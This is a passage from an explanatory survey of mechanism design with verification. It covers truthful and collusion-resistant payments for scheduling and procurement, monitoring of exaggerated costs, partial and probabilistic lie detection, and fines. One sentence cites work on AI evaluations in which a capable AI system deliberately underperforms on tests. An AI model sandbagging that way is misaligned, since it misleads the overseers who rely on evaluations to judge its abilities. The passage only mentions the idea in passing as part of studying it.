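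The constant has to be large, though. If there are 10 units of work in all, Ferrante and colleagues' formula pays the cheaper owner 90 when 24 would be enough. They acknowledge that their payments can be expensive, and say that the earlier payments of Auletta and colleagues cost less but work only for a finite list of possible costs. Ferrante and colleagues' formula also needs a known upper limit on costs and a minimum gap between possible speeds, or else rounding.

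The extra allocation rules do not help with the makespan of machines that differ only in overall speed, because an unmonitored truthful mechanism can already reach the optimum. They do help with other goals, such as minimising the sum of finishing times weighted by each job's importance. Archer and Tardos showed that, for this goal, no unmonitored truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2/√3, about 1.155. The best schedule must therefore sometimes give a machine more work when it becomes slower. Auletta and colleagues showed that a truthful mechanism that verifies under-reports can reach the optimum exactly, or come as close as desired with a fast algorithm if the number of machines is fixed.

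Papers in this area call the condition "weak monotonicity", but the phrase means something else in unmonitored scheduling. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026) uses it for the requirement that no cycle of two types has negative weight.

### Owners who lie together

The mechanisms so far protect the designer against owners who act alone. In the single-task example with machines that need 4, 6 and 9 hours, second-price payment gives the winner 6. If the 6-hour owner reports 8.9, the winner receives 8.9 and the two owners can share the extra 2.9. Penna and Ventre report that, without verification, a mechanism can be collusion-resistant only if it chooses the same outcome whatever the agents report. They note in later work that such a mechanism has no finite approximation ratio, because the machine that always gets the task may be arbitrarily slow.

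This impossibility holds only when the set of possible costs is rich enough. When each agent's cost can take only two values, *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) gives collusion-resistant mechanisms that respond to reports.

Verification of under-reports makes much more possible. Penna and Ventre first consider agents who each either get a job or don't, with costs between 0 and a known limit *ℓ*. Each agent has a threshold, the highest report at which it would still get the job, given the others' reports. To resist coalitions of up to *c* agents, the designer pays

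- *cℓ* to an agent who gets a job,
- *cℓ* minus its threshold to an agent who does not,
- nothing to an agent it catches under-reporting.

An agent is paid exactly the threshold more for getting the job than for not getting it, so an agent acting alone faces the same choice as under second-price payment. But the winner's payment is now constant, so no accomplice can raise it. Colluders could still gain by lowering the losers' thresholds, but someone would have to win with a report that is too low, and the designer would catch that agent.

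With a cost limit of 10 and coalitions of up to three owners, *cℓ* is 30 in the single-task example. The 4-hour owner receives 30 and makes a profit of 26. The other two have thresholds of 4, so each receives 26 for doing nothing. If all three collude and nobody gets caught, the winner needs at least 4 hours, so its profit is at most 26. It has also reported at least its true time, so the losers' thresholds are at least 4 and they get at most 26 each. If the 4-hour owner instead claims 1 hour, the others receive 29 each, but it loses its payment and still spends 4. The coalition's total falls from 78 to 54.

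The constant must be as large as *cℓ* because a caught agent's partners keep their payments. The *c* − 1 partners can collect at most *cℓ* each, or *c*(*c* − 1)*ℓ* together. An honest coalition makes at least *cℓ* − *ℓ* per member, which is also *c*(*c* − 1)*ℓ* in total, so the coalition never gains by getting one member caught.

Losing the payment is the only punishment, so the payment has to be large. In the example, the designer spends 82 on a task that costs 4. If the designer could fine liars, it could subtract 20 from every payment, including the zero that a caught liar receives, without changing how any agent's options compare. The winner would then receive 10 and the losers 6 each, for a total of 22, and a caught liar would owe 20.

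This construction works with every coalition if the designer chooses an optimal outcome, breaks ties in a fixed order, and never lowers any agent's threshold when another agent's cost rises. Penna and Ventre then apply collusion-resistance to a single owner whose type takes many numbers to describe. They treat the owner as a coalition of imaginary agents, one for each possible outcome, and an agent "gets the job" if the designer chooses its outcome. A lie about the owner's type becomes a joint lie by the coalition, which the payments already deter. The owner receives the sum of the imaginary agents' payments.

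With monitoring, a truthful mechanism can reach the exact optimum for any objective that never improves when an agent's cost rises, including the makespan on unrelated machines, even though machine owners can delay their work at no cost to themselves. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the agents' costs.

The payments can be very large. Two machines and three tasks allow eight assignments, and machine 2 would need 260 hours to do all three tasks, so the limit on costs must be at least 260. Each owner then has eight imaginary agents and makes a profit of at least 8 × (8 × 260 − 260) = 14,560. Compensation-and-bonus, which requires costly delays, pays the two owners a total of 340 for the same 60-hour schedule. Penna and Ventre establish only which outcomes are reachable and do not consider the size of the payments.

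This mechanism deters each owner from lying alone, but not several owners with complex types from lying together. Penna and Ventre's 2014 paper gives optimal mechanisms that resist coalitions of any size for a wide class of goals, including total cost. According to their 2008 paper, an earlier version of that construction could not handle goals that depend on the worst-off agent, such as the makespan.

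## What is gained by holding agents to the costs they exaggerate?

Verifying under-reports makes optimal outcomes achievable, but the known payments can be many times the cost of the work. Monitoring over-reports achieves the same outcomes with much lower payments. Under this monitoring, the designer does nothing about under-reports, so an agent that reported too low a cost does the work at its true cost and keeps the agreed payment.

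### Paying each agent its reported cost

Suppose the designer uses first-price payments, and let *t* and *b* be an agent's true and reported costs for the chosen outcome. An honest agent receives and spends *t*, while an agent that exaggerates receives *b* and must spend *b*, so both end with zero. An agent that understates its cost receives *b* but spends *t*, so it loses the difference. No report brings more than zero, whatever the rivals report, so the mechanism is truthful. It also satisfies the participation constraint.

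As Serafino and colleagues point out, this argument does not depend on the allocation rule. The designer may give more work to slower machines, minimise the makespan or use a rough approximation algorithm, and the payments remain truthful. Without monitoring, each of these choices can make truthful payments impossible.

The same argument applies to groups. Each member of a coalition gets at most zero, whatever the other members report, so the coalition's total is at most zero, which it can get by reporting honestly. First-price payments are therefore collusion-resistant for groups of any size, even if members pay one another.

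In the three-machine example, the designer now pays 4 for the task instead of 6. The payment stays at 4 even if the 6-hour owner reports 8.9, because it depends only on the winner's own report. Penna and Ventre's collusion-resistant payments, which rely on catching under-reports, came to 82 for the same task.

The total payment falls from 30 to 5 for the five-edge path and from 110 to 10 for the ten-edge version. In the example with two machines and three tasks, the designer pays 55 + 60 = 115 for the 60-hour schedule, compared with 340 under compensation-and-bonus payments that satisfy the participation constraint.

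### Honesty that only ties

These figures depend on agents reporting honestly, but an agent does equally well by exaggerating its cost, so every report at or above the true cost is a dominant strategy.

If the 4-hour owner reports 7 and the 6-hour owner is honest, the slower machine gets the task and finishes two hours later than the faster one would have, though nobody loses money. If each owner on the five-edge path claims 3, the path appears to cost 15, and the buyer chooses the rival path, which costs 10. Under the theorem, agents can't profit from such reports, but they may still make them.

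A small outside motive is enough to make an owner misreport, since one who slightly prefers an idle machine can claim a prohibitive cost and lose nothing. Imperfect enforcement can also make exaggeration profitable. If the 4-hour owner can put a tenth of each enforced idle hour to use and reports 5.9, it receives 5.9 and bears 4 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 5.71, so it gains 0.19. Even when enforcement is perfect, an owner whose pay always equals its cost gains nothing by making its machine faster.

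Serafino and colleagues call compensation-and-bonus "unnecessarily complex" because plain compensation already makes a mechanism truthful and collusion-resistant. Plain compensation does have both properties, but Nisan and Ronen wanted strong truthfulness, a stricter standard that their bonus meets and plain compensation does not. The bonus can be as small as the designer likes.

The bonus makes collusion possible. In the version that satisfies the participation constraint, each owner's bonus is the time its presence saves, judged partly by the rivals' declarations. Suppose the owner of machine 2 claims 200 hours instead of 100 for each of tasks 1 and 3, which it will not be doing. The schedule stays the same, but machine 2 alone would now appear to need 460 hours rather than 260. The owner of machine 1 therefore receives 200 more, which the two can share. Plain compensation protects against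 such groups, but it gives owners no strict reason to be honest. If the designer shrinks the bonuses to a total of less than *h*, no group can gain *h* or more.

### The cycle test with monitoring

Kovács and colleagues adapt the cycle test to this setting. The weight of an arrow is still the extra cost of a lie, but an agent who lies now bears the larger of its true cost and its reported cost for the outcome the lie leads to. This makes the arrows for exaggerations heavier and no arrow lighter.

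Without monitoring, the rule under which a report of 5 loses the task and a report of 8 wins it had a cycle of weight −3. With monitoring, an owner with cost 5 who claims 8 must spend 8 instead of 5. This raises the cycle's weight to zero, and paying 8 for winning and nothing for losing gives neither type a reason to lie.

The same thing happens on every cycle. The weight of an arrow from type *a* to type *b* is now at least *b*'s cost for *b*'s outcome minus *a*'s cost for *a*'s outcome. Around a cycle, each type's cost is added once and subtracted once, so these lower limits add up to zero and the cycle cannot be negative. Kovács and colleagues conclude that every allocation rule has truthful payments under monitoring when agents choose from a finite list of types. Serafino and colleagues' first-price argument does not need a finite list and also provides resistance to collusion.

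The graph also shows that, with finitely many types, payments can make honesty strictly better than every lie exactly when every cycle has positive weight. The designer can then subtract a small amount from each arrow's weight and still find payments. Under the odd rule above, the cycle has weight zero, so any payments that make honesty optimal leave owners with costs 5 and 8 indifferent between their two reports.

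The ordinary rule, under which the lowest report wins, does better. Suppose the rivals report 6 and 9 and the owner's cost could be 4, 5 or 8. Without monitoring, the cycle between 4 and 5 has weight zero, because an owner with either cost wins with either report. With monitoring, an owner with cost 4 who claims 5 must spend an extra hour, so the cycle has weight 1. The other cycles have weights of 3 or 4. Some payments therefore give every type a strict incentive to report honestly, but first-price payments do not.

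Kovács and colleagues use the graph to find the smallest charges when agents pay the designer. Their formula can be reversed to give the smallest payments when the designer pays the agents and never charges them. The payment to each type is then the negative of the weight of the lightest path starting at that type's point. In the example, this gives the first-price payments. The lightest path from cost 4 leads to the losing report of 8 and has weight −4, so the payment is 4. For cost 5, the payment is 5.

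### When can the budget fall below total cost?

Under the participation constraint, the designer must cover every honest agent's cost, so payments must total at least the cost of the chosen outcome. Serafino and colleagues study the case where agents have to take part and the designer still never charges anyone.

The designer can then subtract a discount from each first-price payment. If the discount doesn't depend on the agent's own report, it lowers the agent's utility equally for every report, so the mechanism remains truthful. The discount may depend on other agents' reports, but then a group could manipulate it. A designer who wants to keep collusion-resistance can make it a fixed sum.

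The ban on charges limits the discount to the lowest reported cost that the agent could end up with, given the others' reports. If some report would bring that cost to zero, the discount must be zero too. This applies to every edge on the cheapest path, because an edge can always report a cost so high that it isn't chosen and then incurs no cost. The bill of 5 for the five-edge path is therefore the lowest possible, even when owners must take part.

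Discounts also fail when the designer places several public facilities, such as clinics along a road, and reimburses residents for their travel. A resident who claims to live where a clinic will stand has a reported cost of zero. If there are more than twice as many residents as clinics, placing the clinics slightly off their best positions saves nothing, because a resident can claim to live at the new spot. Monitoring still helps, since VCG would make residents pay. A resident's presence can only draw clinics away from where the others would want them, so VCG payments to residents are never positive.

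A discount that depends on the agent's own report is riskier. An agent that exaggerates breaks even before the discount, so its utility is minus the discount. If the discount shrinks as the reported cost rises, the agent gains by exaggerating. A discount that grows with the reported cost avoids this, but an agent that can get out of the work may then prefer to. For example, if the buyer of the path paid only 75% of each reported cost, every agent on it would rather report a cost too high to be chosen.

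### Siting an unwanted facility

Discounts do work when the designer places something everybody wants far away, such as a landfill. Serafino and colleagues put it on a line of fixed length, and a resident's cost is that length minus the distance to the site. Suppose the line has length 10, with six residents at 0 and four at 10. The best site is at 10, where the six bear no cost and the four bear 10 each. Because the six have zero cost, no discount is possible in this case, and the designer must pay 40.

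If the designer moves the site inwards to 9, the six residents bear a cost of 1 each and the four bear 9 each, for a total cost of 42. Now nobody can be more than 9 away from the site, so every reported cost is at least 1, and the designer can subtract 1 from every payment. The six receive nothing and the four receive 8 each, for a total payment of 32.

| Distance moved from the end | Total cost to residents | Total payments | Cost left with residents |
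|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 42 | 32 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A designer with a budget of 20 can therefore afford a site 2.5 from the end. The payments rise again if the site moves past the middle of the line.

Serafino and colleagues present this as a trade of solution quality for money. But most of the saving comes at the residents' expense. Each unit of movement saves the designer 8 and adds 2 to the total cost, and the residents bear both amounts. The monitoring assumption is also harder to accept here than for travel costs. A designer can ask for travel receipts, but it is less clear how a designer would make a household suffer the nuisance it has exaggerated.

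### VCG with monitoring

A designer who has money to spare can use it to give agents a reason to be honest. Fotakis and colleagues add a bonus to the first-price payment that shrinks as the designer's objective gets worse. Let *μ* be the value of that objective for the chosen outcome, calculated from the reports, with lower values being better. The payment is

payment = (agent's reported cost for the chosen outcome) + *h* − *μ*,

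where *h* may depend on the other agents' reports but not on the agent's own. If *μ* is the total cost, this is the ordinary VCG payment. Other objectives are possible because the first term reimburses the agent separately.

An honest agent's utility is *h* − *μ*. An agent that exaggerates also breaks even on the work, so its utility is *h* minus the value of *μ* that its lie produces. An agent that understates its cost by *δ* loses *δ* as well. The mechanism is therefore truthful exactly when two conditions hold:

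- *Monotonicity:* an exaggerated report never lowers *μ*.
- *Continuity:* a report that understates the cost of the resulting outcome by *δ* never lowers *μ* by more than *δ*.

Fotakis and colleagues prove that both conditions hold if the designer exactly minimizes an objective with two properties over a set of outcomes that does not depend on the reports. When an agent's cost rises, the objective must never improve, and it must never worsen by more than that rise. The second property is called *1-Lipschitz*. Total cost has both properties, and so does the makespan, since an extra hour on one machine delays the finish by at most an hour.

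This is enough to stop an agent from gaining by lying. At the agent's true cost, the honest outcome is at least as good as the one a lie would produce, because the designer minimises the objective for honest reports. If the agent exaggerated its cost, evaluating the lie's outcome at the true cost instead of the reported one can't raise *μ*. If it understated its cost by *δ*, doing so raises *μ* by at most *δ*, which is what the agent loses on the work.

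For the two machines and three tasks, let *h* be the makespan if the other machine did all the tasks. The owner of machine 1 then receives 55 + 260 − 60 = 255, and the owner of machine 2 receives 60 + 85 − 60 = 85. These payments equal those under compensation-and-bonus, but here the designer calculates them from the reports alone, without knowing the actual hours.

### A strict reason for honesty

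VCG with monitoring meets Nisan and Ronen's stricter standard for the makespan, provided that task times can be any positive numbers and the designer finds the best schedule. If an owner misstates its time for a task, then for some reports by its rivals, that task decides the makespan and the best rival's time lies between the owner's true time and its claim. The owner then wins a task it should have lost or loses one it should have won, and either mistake lowers its utility. Every lie therefore does worse than honesty in some cases and never does better.

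Ties remain in other cases. For example, if the owner of machine 1 claims 15 hours for task 1 instead of 10, the machine's reported load rises from 55 to 60, but the makespan stays at 60, so the owner loses nothing. If the owner claims 16 hours, it loses 1.

For total cost, the designer can pay less by scaling the objective down. Setting *μ* to *λ* times the total cost, with *λ* between 0 and 1, still satisfies both conditions and leads to the same outcome. In the single-task example, a winner that reports *b* receives *b* + *λ*(6 − *b*), so the honest 4-hour owner receives 4 + 2*λ*. Setting *λ* = 0 gives first-price payment, and *λ* = 1 gives second-price payment.

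| 4-hour owner's utility when it reports | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = ½ | *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (honest, paid 4 + 2*λ*) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5.9 (wins, works 5.9 hours) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 3 (wins, works 4 hours) | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 7 (loses the task) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner is indifferent between honesty and exaggerating its cost at *λ* = 0, and between honesty and understating it at *λ* = 1. For any *λ* in between, honesty is strictly better than all three lies, and the designer can choose how much to pay for that incentive. The five-edge path costs 5 + 25*λ*, so a *λ* of 0.01 raises the total payment from 5 to 5.25 and gives the honest owner of each edge a gain of 0.05. An owner that would lose the task anyway remains indifferent between most reports, since it does no work for the designer to monitor.

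Rivals can still inflate the winner's payment. If the 6-hour owner reports 8.9, the 4-hour owner receives 2.9*λ* more. The designer can prevent this by giving every owner the same bonus, *K* − *λ* × (total cost), for a fixed *K*. This is a scaled form of what Fotakis and colleagues call an *equal-cost* mechanism, which gives all honest agents the same utility. Exaggerating cannot raise the bonuses because it cannot lower the total cost. A coalition of *c* members that understates its costs by *δ* in total raises its bonuses by at most *cλδ* and loses *δ* on the work, so it can't gain if *λ* is at most 1/*c*.

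With three owners, costs of at most 10 and *λ* = 0.01, a *K* of 0.1 is enough to satisfy the participation constraint. Each owner receives a bonus of 0.06, including the two that do no work, and the designer pays 4.18 in all. No group can gain by lying, and the 4-hour owner loses a little by any lie. A mechanism can therefore give agents a strict reason to be honest and still resist collusion, as long as the designer knows an upper limit on costs. The incentive is tiny, however, and would not outweigh any serious motive to lie.

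### Fast algorithms

The theorem of Fotakis and colleagues requires an exact minimum, which may take too long to compute. For unrelated machines, the usual approximation algorithm first finds the smallest time *T* in which the machines could finish all the work if tasks could be split between them, with no machine given any part of a task that would take it longer than *T* in full. It then assigns each task to one machine at random, with probabilities that match the split. No machine works longer than 2*T*, and *T* is at most the best makespan, so the ratio is at most 2. The payment uses *T* in place of *μ*.

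The bar on long tasks breaks continuity. Suppose task A takes machine 1 10 hours and machine 2 6 hours. Machine 1 also has 3.5 hours of other work and machine 2 has 4, and neither can pass that work on. For any *T* below 10, the bar excludes machine 1 from task A, so machine 2 must do everything in 6 + 4 = 10 hours, and the smallest *T* is 10. If the owner of machine 1 claims 7 hours for task A, the designer can split the task evenly, and both machines appear to finish in 7 hours. The owner loses 3 hours half the time, or 1.5 on average, but the lie lowers *T* by 3, so the owner gains 1.5 overall.

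Fotakis and colleagues therefore restrict the mechanism to *restricted-related* machines, where each task has a publicly known size and each owner's private information is its machine's speed and the list of tasks it can do. For this case they report a fast mechanism that is truthful in expectation and has a ratio of 2. An owner can no longer understate the time of just one task, because a false speed changes all its times together. In the example, the owner would also have to claim 2.45 hours for its own 3.5 hours of work, and the designer could then choose more than one split. If machine 1 gets the largest share of task A that it can appear to handle, the owner gains nothing by lying. With an even split the owner still gains 0.45, so truthfulness depends on how the algorithm chooses among schedules with the same *T*.

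In a *covering problem*, the designer buys a set of items that meets some requirement, and adding items to the set never violates that requirement. Examples include buying a path and hiring the cheapest set of contractors to serve every district. Fotakis and colleagues prove that, for these problems, VCG with monitoring cannot be truthful if the algorithm's approximation ratio is fixed at any value above 1, so the algorithm must be exact or come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

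The proof starts from a case where the algorithm reaches its worst-case ratio *α*, so the set it picks costs exactly *α* times the cheapest one. Some item in that set doesn't belong to the cheapest set. If the item's owner reports a slightly higher cost for it, the chosen set costs more than *α* times the cheapest, and the algorithm must switch. If the new set is cheaper than the old one was, the exaggeration has lowered *μ*, which violates monotonicity. If it costs the same, the argument can be repeated with an item from the new set. The sets the algorithm has abandoned are now too expensive to return to, and there are only finitely many sets, so the cost must eventually fall.

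The damage is limited because an honest agent's loss, with *h* set to zero, is at most *α* times the smallest loss it could achieve by lying. The theorem also applies only to this payment schedule. The same approximate algorithm is fully truthful with first-price payments, although an agent then does equally well by exaggerating its costs.

For unrelated machines too, first-price payments already give a fast truthful mechanism with monitoring whose ratio doesn't grow with the number of machines. Fotakis and colleagues leave open whether one exists. An algorithm by Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos, which Li cites, quickly finds a schedule with a ratio of at most 2 when the times are known, and first-price payments make any algorithm truthful. Without monitoring, the limits for ten machines were 10 and, with randomisation, 5.5.

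The designer can even make honesty the only dominant strategy by using the first-price mechanism with probability 99% and second-price payments for each task otherwise. Exaggerations that are harmless to the agent under first-price payments then risk a loss. With ten machines, the average ratio is at most 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08.

The open question therefore matters mainly to a designer who has no money to hand out. Such a designer can't use first-price payments but can use VCG with monitoring and *h* = 0, which only ever charges machine owners, and can collect the charge as a delay. In the accepted version of their paper, Fotakis and colleagues also leave open the problem of describing all the payments that are truthful under monitoring. A solution would show the lowest possible payments for each algorithm.

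## What if only some lies can be caught, or only some of the time?

First-price payments keep agents honest only if every exaggeration costs the agent the full exaggerated amount. A designer may be able to rule out only some lies, or may catch a lie only some of the time. Some checks that look strong are then useless, while some weak ones are enough to support any allocation rule, though with a drawback.

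### When agents can tell only certain lies

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) models *partial verification*, where an agent can tell some lies without risk but cannot tell others at all, perhaps because it lacks a required document.

Caragiannis and colleagues adapt a three-type example from this literature. The types can be thought of as weak, middling and strong applicants for a place on a course, and each applicant values a place at 1. Applicants can pass for at most one level stronger than they are. The designer wants to admit middling and strong applicants and reject weak ones.

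If the designer insists on honest reports, it must admit everyone who claims to be middling, and weak applicants can make that claim. To stop them, it must pay 1 to anyone who admits to being weak. The designer could instead admit only those who claim to be strong. Middling applicants then exaggerate by one grade and get in, while weak applicants cannot claim to be strong. The designer gets the outcome it wanted without paying anyone, but it relies on middling applicants lying.

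The revelation principle fails here. In its usual proof, the designer tells each agent's lie for the agent, so a middling applicant who would have said "strong" can say "middling" and be treated the same way. But a weak applicant who could never have said "strong" can also say "middling" and get that treatment.

Green and Laffont identified when the principle still holds. Their *nested range condition* requires that if type A can claim to be B, and B can claim to be C, then A can claim to be C. The condition fails for the applicants, because a weak applicant can pass for middling and a middling one for strong, but a weak one cannot pass for strong. It holds for machine owners who can overstate their costs by any amount.

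When the condition fails, it can be hard to work out which lies a mechanism should exploit. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that deciding whether a goal can be reached without payments is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. The problem remains NP-complete even with two outcomes and at most two false reports per type.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, trace the failure of the revelation principle to a model in which a claim and its proof are the same thing. In their version, the agent first reports its type, and the designer then chooses a test. A middling applicant can report honestly and take a test that only middling and strong applicants pass. A weak applicant who claims to be middling faces the same test and fails. When the designer chooses the test, the revelation principle holds for any collection of tests. Schweighofer-Kodritsch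 and Strausz, in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, similarly find that a general revelation principle from 1982 covers evidence directly, and that a designer generally does better if the contract can control which evidence an agent presents.

Choosing the test at random can help further. Suppose Ann and Bob can pass one test, Ann and Carol can pass another, and the designer wants to give Ann a good worth 10 and the others a good worth 6. If the designer always used the same test, either Bob or Carol could pass it and take Ann's good. Instead, the designer tosses a coin to choose which test to give anyone who claims to be Ann, and gives nothing to anyone who fails. Ann always passes. Bob and Carol would each pass half the time and get 5 on average, so they prefer to be honest and take the 6.

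### Why ruling out large lies does not help

Caragiannis and colleagues show that ruling out large lies does not help the designer when the possible types form a convex set. If an agent can report any type within some distance of its true one, and nothing further away, the designer can support only the allocation rules that were already truthful without verification, however small that distance is. The proof uses a 2008 theorem by Aaron Archer and Robert Kleinberg.

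Ruling out large lies can leave the required payment unchanged if small lies are still possible. In the earlier example, the owner gets 10 units of work if it reports a cost of up to 2 per unit, and 4 units if it reports a cost between 2 and 5. An owner whose true cost is 1 must receive 32, a profit of 22. Now suppose the designer can rule out every lie larger than 0.01. An owner can still overstate its cost by 0.01, so its profit from reporting honestly must exceed that of an owner whose cost is 0.01 higher by about 0.01 times the units of work. From a cost of 5 down to a cost of 1, these differences add up to 3 × 4 + 1 × 10 = 22, so the designer must still pay 32.

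The result needs a continuum of types. If the only possible costs were 1, 3 and 6, a designer who could rule out lies larger than 0.01 would rule out every lie.

Voting has the same problem even though the set of possible votes is finite. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if each of three or more candidates can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting its ranking, then one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this holds even when a voter can lie only by swapping two adjacent candidates in its ranking.

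Their proof breaks a large lie into swaps of adjacent candidates, which can turn any ranking into any other without swapping the same pair twice. Suppose one swap changes the winner from A to B. If neither a voter with the old ranking nor one with the new ranking can gain by pretending to be the other, the swap must have moved B ahead of A. Since no pair is swapped twice, A was also ahead of B in the original ranking. Each new winner is therefore a candidate the voter originally liked less than the previous one, and the voter cannot gain from the full lie. So a rule that is safe against single swaps is safe against every lie, and the original theorem applies. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open whether a voting rule could do better by counting on voters to misreport.

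### Why direction matters

One-sided limits on lying avoid this problem. If owners can overstate their costs but not understate them, every arrow in the graph for the cycle test points from a lower cost to a higher one, so there are no cycles. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional incentive compatibility*, prove that any allocation rule then has truthful payments when the type is a single number. The designer pays each type enough to outweigh the lies open to it, and higher-cost types cannot claim that payment because they cannot understate their costs. Timing the work achieves less, because it cannot expose an owner whose false report brings it no work.

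Being able to implement more rules does not necessarily let the designer pay less. Consider again the rule that orders 4 units of work from an owner whose cost is 1 per unit and 10 units from an owner whose cost is 3, for payments of 24 and 30. The low-cost owner makes a profit of 20, the same as it would make by claiming a cost of 3. If the designer instead orders 10 units from both types for 30, the low-cost owner still makes 20, and the designer gets 6 more units from it for an extra payment of 6. The designer would choose the first rule only if it valued those units at less than 1 each.

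Krähmer and Strausz point out that, in general, an uneven rule costs as much in information rents as the smallest falling rule that lies above it. They find that the designer often does not use the new freedom to choose uneven rules. This freedom helps when low-cost owners also supply goods the designer values much less, or when owners' outside opportunities depend on their types.

A designer who cares about money benefits from checks that block profitable lies. Sellers want to overstate their costs, and buyers want to understate their values. *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* (Yoon, 2026) studies the sale of one object to bidders whose values are independent of one another and come from a finite set. It shows that preventing bidders from overbidding does not raise the seller's best expected revenue.

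For example, a single buyer might value an object at 10 or 20 with equal probability. Without checks, the seller earns 10 on average, either by charging 10 and always selling or by charging 20 and selling half the time. Preventing overbidding changes nothing, because a buyer who values the object at 10 has no reason to claim 20. Preventing underbidding would let the seller charge the buyer's full value and earn 15 on average. Krähmer and Strausz note that, in typical cases, a designer who can block lies in the profitable direction does as well as one with full information. Owners who sell their work profit by over-reporting their costs, so monitoring over-reports brings payments down to cost.

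### When every lie carries some risk

Caragiannis and colleagues turn to probabilistic detection because of these negative results. They adapt the cycle test by deleting the arrow for every lie that has any chance of being detected. The allocation rule has truthful payments exactly when no cycle of the remaining arrows has negative weight. If every lie carries some risk, no arrows remain, and the designer can implement any allocation rule. The theorem requires that agents' values are bounded and that positive detection probabilities do not shrink towards zero, which is automatic when there are finitely many types.

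Raising every payment in any schedule by the same amount *K* makes lying less attractive relative to honesty by *qK*, because an honest agent always keeps the extra *K* while a liar forfeits it with probability *q*. A large enough *K* therefore outweighs any gain from lying. No fines are needed, because losing a large payment deters lying as much as a fine would.

Caragiannis and colleagues look for the smallest payments that work. Under the odd rule described earlier, a report of 5 loses the task and a report of 8 wins it, which is unworkable without monitoring. Suppose an inspector now exposes either lie 10% of the time. The designer must pay at least 8 to an owner who reports 8. The 5-cost owner could then claim 8 and expect 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2, so it must be paid 2.2 for reporting truthfully and doing no work. But then the 8-cost owner could claim 5 and expect 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, so its own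 pay has to rise by 1.98, which gives the 5-cost owner a reason to lie again. The increases shrink each round, and the payments settle at the amounts in the table.

| Chance of detecting either lie | Pay for reporting 8 and doing the task | Pay for reporting 5 and staying idle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0 |
| 10% | 18.42 | 11.58 |
| 1% | 153.27 | 146.73 |

At a 1% detection rate, an owner who does nothing receives almost 147. The designer can instead go back to payments of 8 and 0 by fining detected lies, with a fine of 22 at 10% detection or 292 at 1%.

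The cheapest truthful schedule is unique because it pays every type the least that any truthful schedule can. If two schedules both keep agents honest and cover their costs, so does the schedule that pays each type the smaller of its two amounts. The cheapest schedule therefore minimises both the average payment and the largest one. For *n* types, a computer can find it quickly by solving *n*² linear inequalities, each with at most two unknown payments. Allowing agents to misreport in predictable ways can lower payments further, but finding the cheapest such scheme is NP-hard in general.

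Probabilistic checks are also powerful in obviously strategyproof mechanisms, in which the worst result of honesty must be at least as good as the best result of lying. Ferraioli and Ventre show that, when types are bounded, these mechanisms can implement any rule while checking only a constant number of agents on average.

### Tests that agents can fail on purpose

Caragiannis and colleagues take the probability of catching each lie as given. In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, that probability depends on which pass–fail test the designer sets after hearing the report, and each type has its own chance of passing each test. The agent can also fail on purpose without the designer knowing.

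Tests are one-sided because agents can fail them on purpose. Suppose type A can always pass a test and type B never can. The designer can reserve a prize for type A by giving it to whoever passes, but cannot reserve it for type B, since type A would fail on purpose. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* builds on the same asymmetry in evaluations of AI systems, where a capable system can underperform but a weak one cannot always fake ability.

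Ball and Kattwinkel then ask when a designer can use just one test for each type. They call one test more *discerning* for type A than another if its results can be converted into results for the other test without changing A's chance of passing or raising any other type's chance. If one test is the most discerning for A, the designer loses nothing by always giving it to agents who claim to be A. If every type has such a test, a single table of passing probabilities is enough to describe the tests.

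When honest agents always pass, such a table is legitimate if A's chance of passing as C is at least the product of A's chance of passing as B and B's chance of passing as C. If all the chances are 0 or 1, this inequality is the nested range condition. The inequality also holds in a simple model of document checks, where each type has its own document and the system overlooks a mismatch with the same probability for every pair of types.

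They use the table to price a good when the buyer can walk away at any time, so the worst punishment for failing a test is not getting the good. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the good costs nothing to make, and honest buyers always pass. A buyer who misstates its value by *d* passes with probability e^(−*d*/50), which is about 82% for a lie of 10 and 37% for a lie of 50. Without tests, the seller's best price is 50, which earns 25 per buyer on average.

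With tests, Ball and Kattwinkel's formula has the seller serve everyone with a value above about 36. The price is 36 for a buyer at that cutoff, 45 for a buyer with a value of 70 and 64 for a buyer with a value of 100. A buyer with a value of 100 could claim 70 to save 19, but would pass the test only 55% of the time, so their expected gain would fall from 36 to 30. The seller earns about 29.6 per buyer, compared with 50 if it knew every value. If the seller could impose unlimited punishments, it would earn nearly 50 even with this imperfect test, so the buyer's right to walk away costs the seller about 20.

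The seller's gain depends on how fast the risk of failing the test grows with the size of the lie when lies are small. Here the risk is proportional to the size of the lie. If it were proportional to the square of that size, tiny lies would carry almost no risk and the seller would earn 25, the same as without a test. A distance-based limit fails for the same reason.

### Large fines, rare checks and false alarms

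If any positive chance of detection is enough, a designer can save on inspections by checking rarely and punishing heavily. Economists associate this advice with Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, which treats fines as cheap to impose and detection as expensive. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* applies it to a home exam on which students report their own scores, from 0 to 1. The examiner retests each student with a small probability *ε* and gives a caught liar a grade of −2/*ε*, so a liar gains at most 1 and expects to lose 2. If *ε* is 1%, that grade is −200.

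Few institutions can impose such a penalty. Suppose the examiner wants to give each student exactly their true score and cannot give a grade below −*ξ*. A student who deserves 0 and claims *x* gets *x* if nobody checks and −*ξ* otherwise, so the examiner must check that claim with probability at least *x*/(*x* + *ξ*). For a claim of full marks (*x* = 1), this is 1% if *ξ* is 99, 20% if *ξ* is 4 and 50% if *ξ* is 1. Under limited liability, where the worst grade is 0, the examiner must check everyone who claims a score above 0.

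So far, honest agents have had nothing to fear from a check. Suppose instead that a lie gains 10, and that a check flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest agents. The designer fines everyone it flags an amount *F*, since it cannot tell the two groups apart. Lying doesn't pay if

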